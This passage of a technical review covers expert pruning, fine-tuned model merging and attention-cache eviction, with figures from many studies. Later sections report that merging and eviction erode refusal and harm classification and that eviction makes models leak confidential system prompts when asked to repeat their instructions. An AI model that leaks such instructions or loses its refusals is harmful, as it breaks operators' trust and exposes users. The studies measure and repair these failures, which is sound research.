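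The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Across the 24 models with a quarter of their experts removed, the share of Lithuanian routing removed correlated at 0.72 with the loss of Lithuanian comprehension. For the first layers alone the correlation was 0.87, so the last layers are only part of the explanation. Qwen3-30B fits poorly, because it had the worst collapse but lost only slightly more Lithuanian routing than English routing, spread evenly over its layers. Putting the removed experts back would test the explanation more directly, and Rasymas and Kvedaras suggest this as a next step.

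The number of experts kept with one calibration text but discarded with another is also a poor predictor of how much quality the model loses. In three of the four models, switching the calibration text between Wikipedia and Europarl changed the set of surviving experts at least as much as switching its language did, but usually affected quality much less.

The damaged models often wrote words that only look Lithuanian. One wrote "pristatėjo" instead of "pristatė" ("presented"). With English calibration and a quarter of the experts removed, 32.6% of the words in completed translations looked Lithuanian but appeared in no reference translation and no output from the original models. With Lithuanian calibration the figure was 6.2%, probably mostly legitimate variation. With English calibration and half the experts removed, 59.4% of the translations meant to be in Lithuanian contained more English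 words than Lithuanian ones.

### Languages that survived without their own calibration text

Other researchers have found that calibration carries over well between languages at moderate pruning levels. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and tested it on multiple-choice questions in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. English calibration text stayed competitive in all seven languages at those levels, but when they pruned more aggressively, performance fell faster with English text than with text in the test language.

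Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, calibrated the same model on translations from English into German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic. They removed half the experts and tested translation to and from five languages, three of which (Russian, Spanish and Mandarin) were not in the calibration data. The average score on a scale from 0 to 1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.930, while removing experts at random gave far worse results.

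Lithuanian suffered with only a quarter of the experts gone, and it collapsed on multiple-choice questions too, so neither the amount of pruning nor the test format explains why it fared so much worse. A likelier reason is that all seven languages in the first study, and the three unseen ones in the second, are common on the web. A model may have learned them well enough to have several experts that can process each one.

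The methods also differed. Salim and colleagues looked for the set of experts that best reproduces each layer's output, rather than using REAP. Martin and colleagues ranked experts by the total weight the router gives them, and their calibration data included text in four languages besides English. They also kept more experts in the layers where a language's routing differs most from English routing, which are mainly the first and last. Lithuanian and English routing diverge in the same places, so this rule might have protected Lithuanian as well. When Martin and colleagues used REAP and removed the same number of experts from every layer, the translation score on their four calibration languages was 0.801, against 0.864 for their own method. Nobody has varied the language, the importance score and the model one at a time, so it is not clear how much each contributes.

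In both lines of research, pruning harms a model's ability to write in a language more than its ability to read it. Martin and colleagues removed 87.5% of the experts and then retrained the model. The score for translation into English fell only from 0.958 to 0.930, but the score for translation out of English fell from 0.926 to 0.812. Retraining also worked less well for Bengali and Egyptian Arabic than for the more widely used languages.

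### Text, code and medicine

The experts a model uses most can differ even more between subjects than between languages. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, recorded which experts Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses for Wikipedia text and for Python code. On average, 16.4% of the 64 experts a layer used most for Wikipedia were also among the 64 it used most for Python, less than the 25% expected if both sets were chosen at random from the layer's 256 experts.

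Ranking experts with unsuitable calibration text can be worse than choosing them at random. Keeping the 128 experts that code uses most preserves 81.3% of the routing for code, but keeping the 128 that Wikipedia text uses most preserves only 38.0% of it. A random half of the experts would preserve about 50%. These figures are for rankings by use, and REAP's rankings can differ considerably.

An engineer who needs a model for only one subject can use this separation. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026), who was not involved in REAM, used REAP to remove half the experts from the same model, with a calibration set that was 70% code and tool use. The pruned model solved 89.6% of HumanEval+ problems, compared with 89.0% before pruning, but its MBPP+ score fell from 77.2% to 72.8%. Perplexity rose by 2.1% on code and by 131% on general chat, even though the other 30% of the calibration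 text was general. The pruned model is therefore much worse at predicting general text, but the rise in perplexity does not show which abilities it lost.

Even with suitable calibration text, the best importance score varied by model. REAP did 2.4 points better than ranking experts by total router weight on Qwen3.6, but 12.8 points worse on Gemma 4. Pruning experts at random ruined both models.

Medical calibration has a similar effect. In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026) pruned four models using 128 examples of biomedical tasks and compared five importance scores with random removal. Such a small sample can be enough because a few examples from a subject activate a small and stable set of experts, as Dong, Peng and colleagues found in *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot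 Demonstrations*.

Pruning with most of the scores preserved biomedical performance fairly well until half the experts were gone, though the result varied by model and task. Randomly removing half the experts cut performance on written biomedical tasks by 19% to 75%. General ability declined as soon as experts were removed, under all the methods. GPT-OSS, the model with the fewest experts, lost an average of 32.4% of its general performance when only an eighth of its experts were removed.

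Some of the damage within medicine did not show up in task scores. GPT-OSS kept 96.9% of its performance on written biomedical tasks after half its experts were removed using one of the better importance scores. Its summaries of scientific papers also kept their ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. But three language models used as judges found claims unsupported by the source in 17.3% of the summaries, compared with 10.5% when 37.5% of the experts were removed.

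### Mosaic Pruning

In *Mosaic Pruning*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to keep experts for many subjects in a single pruned model. They start with calibration text from several domains and keep a core of experts that together best reproduce each layer's output. They then sort the calibration tokens into clusters, which stand for subjects, and measure how well each remaining expert reproduces the layer's output on each cluster when it runs alone. They group experts that do well and badly on the same clusters, and keep one expert from each group.

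To pick the survivor, the method measures how unevenly an expert's routing probability is spread over the N calibration tokens:

S = Σₜ qₜ · log₂(N · qₜ)

where qₜ is token t's share of the expert's total probability. An expert with the same probability on every token scores 0. One with equal probability on an eighth of the tokens and none on the rest scores log₂ 8 = 3. The most specialised expert in each group is therefore the one that stays.

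The table compares this method with a search for the experts that best reproduce each layer's output on C4 web text. Scores are in percent.

| Model | Experts kept | Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 of 8 | Search on C4 | 22.37 | 3.80 | 1.22 | 1.55 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 of 8 | Mosaic Pruning | 28.35 | 3.00 | 71.34 | 10.89 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 40 of 60 | Search on C4 | 16.76 | 5.40 | 1.83 | 1.95 |
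| Qwen1.5-MoE | 40 of 60 | Mosaic Pruning | 21.91 | 7.20 | 3.05 | 8.17 |

Mosaic Pruning did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but its large gain on HumanEval calls for caution. HumanEval and MBPP both consist of short Python problems, so we would expect a model that solves 71% of one to solve more than 11% of the other. The paper gives no scores for the unpruned models on these four tests, so we don't know how much of their performance the pruned models kept.

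The comparison changes both the calibration text and the method. To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues also ran the search on their mixed text and tested the results on seven general multiple-choice benchmarks. The mixed text made almost no difference to Mixtral's average (72.8% against 72.7%) and lowered Qwen's from 55.1% to 49.5%. Mosaic Pruning reached 74.0% on Mixtral and 59.1% on Qwen. Broader text alone did not help on these benchmarks, but the paper does not report the same comparison for mathematics and code, where broader text would matter most.

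Qwen's 59.1% average also includes a loss on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy fell from 78.9% to 38.1% after pruning. Gains on the other six tests more than made up for it, so the average rose from the unpruned model's 57.6%. Removing the same number of experts at random left BoolQ accuracy at 39.1%, which suggests that the choice of experts was not the main cause of the drop.

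### The limits of broader calibration text

Adding a missing subject to the calibration text can work well when pruning is moderate. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored the experts of Qwen3.6 separately on biomedical and general examples and averaged the scores. With half the experts removed, the general performance score rose from 0.689 to 0.915, and the two biomedical scores each fell by less than 0.01.

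With three quarters of the experts removed, keeping more experts for one subject left fewer for the other. General performance rose from 0.387 to 0.597, but accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions fell from 66.5% to 56.3%. The share of scientific summaries with unsupported claims doubled from 17.9% to 35.8%.

In Chen and Yao's routing data, the 128 experts that Wikipedia text uses most and the 128 that code uses most together make up 198 of the 256 experts in a layer. Keeping both sets would leave only 58 experts, or 23%, to remove, even without setting any aside for other languages or subjects.

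Salim and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding more text of the same kind once the calibration set contained a small number of sequences. They recommend broad text that resembles a model's original training data when developers do not know how people will use the model. Calibrating on C4 instead of mathematics problems gave higher scores on general knowledge (61.7% against 58.5% on MMLU) and slightly lower scores on mathematics (38.9% against 40.8% on MathQA). But Mixtral lost nearly all its ability to write code when it was pruned with C4, so pruning with text that looks broad can still remove an important ability.

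Broad calibration text may protect some abilities by accident. Pruned Qwen3-30B scored 22.3% on Lithuanian comprehension when calibrated on English Europarl, but 67.4% when calibrated on English Wikipedia. Rasymas and Kvedaras suggest that foreign names and other non-English material in Wikipedia kept a few of the necessary experts in use, though they did not test this.

Otherwise, someone has to decide which languages and subjects to include. An engineer can add Lithuanian after noticing that it is missing, but the Lithuanian study tested no third language, so it does not show whether the added text would also help Latvian speakers. The results for Russian, Spanish and Mandarin suggest that calibration on several languages can protect others, but developers could easily have found calibration text in those three anyway.

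## Merging fine-tuned models by the size of their changes

Developers who have several fine-tuned versions of one model, such as one for mathematics and one for programming, can combine their weights into a single model that does both jobs, without further training. This merges whole models rather than experts within one model. The units are the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, and the usual importance score is the size of each change. Measuring size requires no calibration data, so developers don't have to choose which languages or subjects that data should cover. However, the size of a change doesn't indicate what the change does.

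### Task vectors and averaging

A task vector lists the changes that fine-tuning made to a base model:

τₜ = θₜ − θ₀

where θ₀ is the base model's weights and θₜ the weights after fine-tuning on task t. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) showed that adding several task vectors to the base can produce one model that does well on all the tasks. Subtracting a task vector can remove a behaviour, such as writing toxic text. The merged model is

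θ = θ₀ + λ · Σ τₜ

where λ sets how strongly the changes apply. With n models and λ = 1/n, this is the plain average of their weights. Averaging discards nothing, but it shrinks every change. If fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.6 in one of three models and left it alone in the other two, the average rises by only 0.2.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a limit on the damage from averaging two models:

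J(average) − ½ · (J(θ₁) + J(θ₂)) ≤ (L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here J is the loss and L is the highest rate at which its slope can change. Models fine-tuned from the same base stay close together, so the limit is small. Models trained separately can be far apart even if they compute the same function, because their neurons may be in a different order.

The limit assumes that both models are near a minimum of the same loss. A model tuned for mathematics may not be near a minimum of the loss for refusing harmful requests, so the formula does not guarantee that the averaged model will still refuse them.

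### TIES-Merging

An important change can shrink in the average because the other models barely changed that weight or changed it in the opposite direction. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, try to prevent this in three steps. They first trim each task vector, keeping its largest changes (20% of them in the standard recipe) and setting the rest to zero. They then elect a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining changes:

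elected sign = sign of Σ τ̂ₜ

where τ̂ₜ is the trimmed task vector. Finally, they average only the non-zero changes that have the elected sign, scale the result and add it to the base.

Suppose fine-tuning changed one weight by +0.9, −0.1 and −0.2 in three models, and all three changes survive trimming. They add up to +0.6, so the elected sign is positive. Only the first change has that sign, so the merged change is +0.9, even though fine-tuning lowered the weight in the other two models. Plain averaging would give +0.2. The table shows how far each result is from each model's own change.

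| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from fine-tuning | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Distance after averaging | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Distance after TIES | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Averaging also moves the weight in the wrong direction for B and C, because the average of the changes has the same sign as their sum. TIES moves it further that way because it leaves out B's and C's changes.

Trimming compares the changes within each model, so it keeps the largest fifth of them, however small they are. The election compares changes between models, so a model whose training changed everything only slightly has its changes discarded in most conflicts. A behaviour that depends on many small changes can disappear at either step.

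However, many small changes don't matter. When Yadav and colleagues kept only the largest 20% of the changes in eleven fine-tuned models, average performance was about the same as with all of them. Reversing the signs of the smallest 80% also had little effect on performance, while reversing the largest 20% seriously reduced it. These tests measured only the task each model was tuned for, so they would not detect the loss of other behaviours. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) also treat small changes as mostly noise, but warn that large ones can obscure subtle, critical features.

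Selecting changes by size often works better than averaging them all. Seven fine-tuned versions of T5-large, a language model, scored an average of 88.8%, each on its own task. Merging the seven into one model scored 59.6% with plain averaging, 73.3% with task arithmetic and 76.9% with TIES.

One experiment shows how much the election matters. Yadav and colleagues merged eleven models in which fine-tuning had adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The separate models averaged 71.4%, and the model merged with TIES scored 66.4%. When the researchers instead took the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, leaving the other steps of TIES unchanged, the merged model scored 72.0%. On these tasks, then, the remaining loss came from electing the wrong signs, and averaging the changes that matched the right signs did no harm. Developers rarely have such signs, because getting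 them requires the joint training that merging is meant to avoid.

### Fisher-weighted merging

Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, score each weight by how sensitive the model's predictions are to it. The score F is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's own predictions, and the merged weight is

θ = Σᵢ λᵢFᵢθᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢFᵢ

where λᵢ is the importance of model i as a whole. If a weight is 0.5 in one model with F = 9 and 0.1 in another with F = 1, and the models are equally important, the merged weight is (4.5 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.46. Plain averaging is the special case in which all the scores are equal.

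Matena and Raffel compute F on the data that trained each model, so a behaviour those examples never exercise does not affect the score. Confident predictions also lower the score, because F depends on p(1 − p), the same product that can make uncertain examples more vulnerable to weight pruning. A model that refuses with high confidence can therefore have less influence on the merge than one that refuses with low confidence. The formula also does not put the models' scores on a common scale, so a model with larger gradients throughout outweighs the others at nearly every weight unless the developer corrects for this with λ.

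Fisher merging clearly beat plain averaging when Matena and Raffel combined five models tuned for the same task. In the T5-large comparison, Fisher merging scored 64.6%, higher than averaging but lower than TIES.

### DARE as a random control

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, discard changes at random. Their method, DARE, sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the survivors by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, about one change in ten survives, at ten times its size. The expected effect on each output of a layer is the same as before:

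(1 − p) · [1/(1 − p)] · Σ Δwⱼxⱼ = Σ Δwⱼxⱼ

where Δwⱼ is the change to weight j and xⱼ is its input.

Any single random draw still adds noise. If n changes contribute equally to an output and each is dropped with probability p, the noise relative to their total effect is √(p/(1 − p)) / √n. When p = 0.9, this is 3/√n, or 3% for 10,000 changes and 150% for four. Random dropping therefore suits behaviours that depend on many changes, but it can destroy one that depends on only a few.

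Yu and colleagues could usually drop 90% of the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights with little loss in performance, and 99% in a 70-billion-parameter model. Dropping changes at random and rescaling the rest beat dropping the smallest changes in most cases, especially at high drop rates. The random method worked when most changes were below about 0.002. When the researchers measured a programming model's changes from an older base model, the changes were much larger, and dropping just 10% of them cut the model's HumanEval score from 63.4% to zero.

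DARE is an imperfect random control for trimming by size, because it rescales the changes it keeps and ordinary trimming does not. Adding the same rescaling to trimming by size makes the results worse. With the smallest 70% of changes removed, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.7% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems without rescaling and 0.4% with it. The largest 30% of changes account for more than 30% of the total effect, so multiplying them by 3.3 makes the total effect too large.

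Yu and colleagues also merged 13-billion-parameter models tuned for mathematics, programming and following instructions. They tried several settings for TIES, keeping 50 to 90% of the changes. The instruction column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Models merged | Method | Instructions | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, mathematics | Task arithmetic | 67.0 | 66.3 | 28.7 |
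| Instructions, mathematics | TIES | 68.6 | 15.8 | 37.8 |
| Instructions, mathematics | DARE, then TIES | 68.7 | 36.2 | 36.6 |
| All three | Task arithmetic | 69.0 | 58.5 | 18.3 |
| All three | TIES | 65.9 | 62.6 | 22.0 |
| All three | DARE, then TIES | 72.5 | 58.0 | 29.3 |

The mathematics model scored 64.2% on GSM8K before merging. Merging it with the instruction model by task arithmetic, which adds the two models' task vectors, preserved that ability. TIES lost about 50 points, so the loss came from its selection of changes by size. The instruction score rose slightly, so that score alone would not have revealed the loss. Dropping changes at random before applying TIES recovered 20 of those points, probably because TIES then trimmed mostly changes that were already zero. When all three models were merged, however, TIES kept more mathematical ability than task arithmetic did, so selection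 by size does not always hurt the same ability.

### Refusal and harm classification

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small open model, each tuned for a different safety behaviour. One rated medical prompts on four levels of harm, and the other refused harmful requests. The refusal model was trained on about 29 times as much data, and its task vector was four to five times as large in every layer. When the two models' changes to a weight had opposite signs, the merge kept the refusal model's sign 73.5% of the time.

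The researchers then repeated the merges with a refusal model trained on as few examples as the classifier. The table shows the percentage of harm levels classified correctly and the percentage of harmful requests refused.

| Model | Harm levels, full data | Refusal, full data | Harm levels, matched data | Refusal, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
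| Refusal model alone | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Plain averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE, then TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

A team that measured only refusal would have judged every merge with the full data a success. Random guessing among four levels would be right about a quarter of the time, so the merged models probably often refused or gave no valid level.

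Plain averaging, which involves no selection, lost 64.3 points of classification accuracy, about 84% of the 76.4 points lost under TIES. The difference in size between the two models' changes could still explain the loss, because averaging halves both sets and leaves the refusal model's four to five times as large as the other model's. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that this difference is the main cause. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so they did not simply cancel out.

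The matched data support that conclusion only in part. Large changes in the refusal model became much rarer, and the merge that began with random dropping kept more classification and less refusal. But averaging and TIES preserved no more classification than before. The refusal model was also weaker on its own, which complicates the comparison. The evidence is not enough to separate three possible causes: the difference in size, interference between the two behaviours, and the halving of every change. Scaling both task vectors to the same length before merging would test the effect of size, as the researchers suggest. Averaging the classifier with the untuned base would test the effect of halving.

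### Refusal after adding a skill

In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. They measured safety by having a classifier judge the answers to a fixed set of prompts. To repair a merge, they generated safety data and optimised the merge again with it, and they had to repeat this for each new merge.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, tested how much the merging method matters. They made 120 merged models from three base models, two task vectors, four methods and five strengths. One task vector added mathematical skill, and the other came from a public model with its refusals removed. They counted an answer as harmful only if two classifiers agreed that it was.

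The effect on safety depended on the base model and the task vector. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 20% of 400 harmful requests. Adding the mathematics vector lowered the rate to as little as 9%, and adding the other vector raised it to as much as 61%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Mistral-7B started at 48%, and both vectors raised its rate, to between 51% and 65%. The apparent gain in safety from the mathematics vector came largely from classifiers misjudging requests for copyrighted text.

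Averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE with TIES gave harmful-answer rates within 3.5 points of each other. Random dropping led to about the same result as selection by size, so selection by size caused little of the loss here. The experiment tests trimming but not sign election, because each merge added a single task vector to a base and there were no sign conflicts to resolve.

Testing with fixed prompts can also miss a weakness. On a subset of 50 requests, merged Qwen models with added mathematics gave harmful answers 10 to 24% of the time when asked plainly and 28 to 38% of the time under adversarial prompting. The corresponding Llama models stayed at 12% or below. The rate for unmerged Qwen rose from 24% to 48%, so merging did not create the weakness.

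### Blending a model with its own base

Merging can also restore something that fine-tuning took away. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended instruction-tuned models with their own bases. They wanted to recover calibrated confidence, which means that a model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. The usual measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

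calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group b) · |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

A model that is always 90% sure but right only 40% of the time has a calibration error of 0.5. Instruction tuning increased this error in all seven models that Hu and colleagues compared on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The safety score comes from ToxiGen, a test based on machine-generated hate speech, and a higher score means a safer model.

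| Share of tuned model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | IFEval | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 70% | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| 90% | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 100% (tuned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

An equal blend of the base and tuned models removed about half of the calibration error that tuning added and was more accurate than either model, but it lost the whole gain in safety. Replacing 10% of the tuned model with the base lost 65% of the safety gain, but only 2% of the gain in following instructions. With the same 10% blend, Qwen2.5-7B's safety test score fell from 82.8 to 58.1. Hu and colleagues state that no blend was less safe than its base, but all nine Qwen blends scored slightly below their base's 60.3.

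The main experiments interpolated only one set of changes and discarded none of them, so the fall in safety seems to come from shrinking those changes, not from a selection score or a conflict with another skill. This makes it more plausible that simply halving the changes destroyed much of the harm classification in the Gemma-3-1B merges. The choice of method also hardly affected calibration. Equal blends of Gemma-3-12B had a calibration error of 0.266 with linear averaging and 0.282 with DARE and TIES.

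### Scoring changes on safety data

If the size of a change does not reveal its effect on safety, developers can measure that effect on safety data. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, made two task vectors for Llama-2-7B-chat, one to reduce harmful answers and one to reduce refusals. They scored each parameter on harmful prompts by

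S = |W · ∇J|

which estimates how much the loss would change if that parameter became zero. Their method, SafePatching, protects the parameters that rank highly for the first task vector but not for the second, and fills the remaining places at random.

The researchers also merged the same two task vectors with four standard methods, after the same kind of random dropping. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers under adversarial prompting, the percentage of harmless prompts refused on two tests, and, in the last column, a general conversation rating out of 10.

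| Method | Harmful answers | Harmless refused, XSTest | Harmless refused, OKTest | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.0 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 6.01 |
| Plain averaging | 14.0 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 6.03 |
| Task arithmetic | 7.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 6.08 |
| TIES | 11.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 6.09 |
| Fisher merging | 76.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.15 |
| SafePatching | 7.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 6.14 |

Fisher merging caused a loss of safety that averaging did not. The merged model gave harmful answers about as often as the model with only the refusal-reducing task vector, whose rate was 86%, so the Fisher scores must have strongly favoured that vector. A difference in scale between the two sets of scores could explain this. Ordinary benchmarks would have missed the loss of safety, because the merged model had the highest conversation rating of all and its average on general ability tests fell by only 0.15 points.

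SafePatching gave no fewer harmful answers than task arithmetic. Its advantage was that it refused fewer harmless prompts.

LED-Merging, from 2025, uses gradients to find the neurons that each behaviour depends on and isolates conflicting changes. SafeMERGE merges only selected layers to preserve safety. Choudhary and colleagues did not try LED-Merging on their two models but recommend testing whether it can keep both refusal and harm classification. A score computed only on requests that a model should refuse might not protect its ability to distinguish four levels of harm.

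## Evicting tokens from the attention cache

Unlike pruning and merging, eviction happens while the model runs. For long texts, the key-value cache can need more memory than the model. *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache at about 48 GB for 128,000 tokens in Phi-3-mini, a small model whose weights take up about 7 GB.

At each step, an attention head turns the latest token into a query vector q and compares it with the key kᵢ of every cached token. The comparison gives each token an attention weight, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values vᵢ:

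pᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

a = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

where d is the length of the vectors. The weights always add up to one. When the software evicts a token, the weights of the remaining tokens grow to fill the gap.

### Five eviction policies

H2O (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) adds up the attention each token has received from all queries so far. It always keeps the most recent tokens and evicts the token with the lowest total among the rest. The method is based on the finding that over 95% of attention weights in OPT models are negligible in almost every layer.

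*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) points out that a running total favours early tokens, because more queries have had the chance to attend to them. A token that gets a weight of 0.01 from each of 1,000 queries totals 10, while one that gets 0.05 from each of 100 queries totals 5. Some versions of H2O divide by the number of queries, which reverses that ranking.

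In *SnapKV*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) score each token in a prompt by the attention it receives from the prompt's last few tokens. They also smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens so that the cache keeps short passages whole. Without this smoothing, they warn, a model might retrieve the country code of a phone number and make up the rest.

TOVA, the policy that Oren and colleagues propose, uses only the current query. It averages each token's attention weight over the heads of a layer and evicts the token with the lowest average.

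K-Norm keeps the tokens with the shortest key vectors, without using queries. Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression*, noticed that short keys usually receive high attention, except in the first two layers and some middle ones. With half its cache evicted this way, a Llama 2 model still found a sentence hidden in a long text 99% of the time. Random eviction lowered accuracy much faster, and keeping the longest keys brought it close to zero.

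StreamingLLM selects tokens by position instead of computing a score, keeping the first few and the most recent. The first tokens are "attention sinks", which attract a lot of attention whatever they contain, and performance drops sharply without them. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks (2023)* reports that this rule lets a model process texts of up to 4 million tokens. But the model cannot look up anything in the middle, because the cache no longer holds it.

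### A later question

Suppose a cache holds three entries from an email, in this order: a greeting, an invoice number and a delivery date. There is room to keep only two. The user first asks about the date, which produces the query (0, 1), and then about the invoice, which produces (1, 0). The table leaves out the scaling by √d.

| Entry | Key | Weight for the date question | Weight for the invoice question | The same after eviction |
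|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | (1, 1) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Invoice number | (3, 0) | 0.04 | 0.84 | – |
| Delivery date | (0, 3) | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

If the software evicts an entry after the first question, H2O, SnapKV and TOVA drop the invoice number because it has received little attention from the queries so far. StreamingLLM also drops it if set to keep one entry from the start and one from the end. K-Norm keeps the greeting, which has the shortest key, but scores the other two equally because their keys are the same length.

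The eviction does little harm on the first question, where the date's weight only rises from 0.84 to 0.88. On the second question, 73% of the attention goes to the greeting. The weights still add up to one, so nothing in the calculation shows that an entry is missing, and the model may output a made-up number.

Li and colleagues found the same dependence on the question in real documents. When they gave Mistral-7B different instructions about the same document, the model attended most to different parts. They also found that the tokens that the end of a prompt attends to most usually stay important while the model writes its answer. SnapKV therefore suits a single question already in the prompt, but a follow-up question may need other tokens.

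Eviction is permanent, so the software can recover a lost entry only by processing the text again. Some methods instead keep every entry and choose which to read at each step. They can correct a bad choice at the next step, but they do not shrink the cache.

### Instructions that fade at different rates

Most tests of eviction give the model a single instruction. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested prompts with several. They applied all five policies to Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using 541 prompts adapted from IFEval. The instructions included, for example, answering in a given language. They compressed only the prompt, once, before the model started its answer.

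Accuracy fell faster for some types of instruction than for others. With StreamingLLM and several instructions in the prompt, the models almost always answered in the required language under light compression, but their accuracy on this instruction fell quickly as compression increased. Some instructions are harder to follow from a partial cache, but that cannot be the only cause, because the ranking of instruction types by accuracy changed at lighter compression in prompts with several instructions than in prompts with one. The pattern also varied with the eviction policy and the model.

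Chen and colleagues then tested a practical case, the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a company puts before every conversation and often wants to keep secret. Their prompt began with a confidentiality instruction, which told the model not to disclose its instructions, followed by a task instruction. Some requests asked the model to do the task. Others asked it to repeat all its previous instructions, and the researchers measured leakage as the share of the task instruction's text that reappeared in the answer.

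The models kept doing the task well even under very high compression, but leakage of the confidential text, minimal at first, soon rose sharply. At the highest compression levels it fell again, because the models had lost too much of the text to repeat it. Low leakage can therefore mean either that the model is following the confidentiality instruction or that it no longer has the text it was supposed to hide. Testing only the task would miss the leakage. Safety instructions in a system prompt could fail in the same way.

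### Keep rates and the order of instructions

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues measured each instruction's keep rate, the share of its tokens still in the cache. When the confidentiality instruction came first, most policies kept far more of the task instruction than of the confidentiality instruction. The difference was largest for StreamingLLM and SnapKV, which also leaked the most.

When the researchers put the task instruction first and the confidentiality instruction second, accuracy on the task fell quickly instead. StreamingLLM, SnapKV and H2O kept more of whichever instruction came last. StreamingLLM does so by design, and in SnapKV the tokens that determine the scores belong to the last instruction. The version of H2O in this study averages attention over queries, and tokens tend to attend to their neighbours, so early tokens get low averages. TOVA tended to spare the confidentiality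 instruction in either order. The researchers suggest that the commanding wording of that instruction attracts attention.

K-Norm came closest to keeping equal shares of both instructions, yet it leaked heavily and followed instructions much worse than the other policies. The keep rate measures how many tokens survive but not which ones. For example, cutting "do not disclose these instructions here" to either "do not disclose" or "these instructions here" gives a keep rate of 50%. K-Norm did well at finding a hidden sentence but not at following several instructions.

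### Protected tokens and equal shares

Chen and colleagues tried two repairs that leave the size of the cache unchanged. The first protects chosen tokens from eviction, in this case the words telling the model not to disclose its instructions and to reply that it can't assist. The second, fair eviction, gives each instruction a share of the cache in proportion to its length:

b_X = b · n_X / n

where b is the total number of tokens to keep, n_X is the length of instruction X and n is the length of the prompt. If a 100-token prompt has a 40-token confidentiality instruction and a 60-token task, and the cache can hold 50 tokens, the instructions keep 20 and 30. The policy then chooses tokens within each instruction. This resembles class quotas for pruning images, except that a score still makes the choice within each group.

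The table shows the average of the rise in task accuracy and the fall in leakage, in points. It covers compression levels from 40 to 70%.

| Policy | Llama3, protected tokens | Qwen2.5, protected tokens | Llama3, fair eviction | Qwen2.5, fair eviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 19.6 | 16.9 | 22.0 | 18.3 |
| SnapKV | 5.1 | 12.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| TOVA | 2.8 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| H2O | 2.0 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
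| K-Norm | 0.1 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

A gain of 22.0 could mean that leakage fell by 44 points and task accuracy did not change. Since the repaired policies evict as many tokens as the originals, these gains measure damage from choosing the wrong tokens. The study does not compare against random eviction, so it does not show how much of the remaining damage evicting that many tokens would cause regardless of which were chosen.

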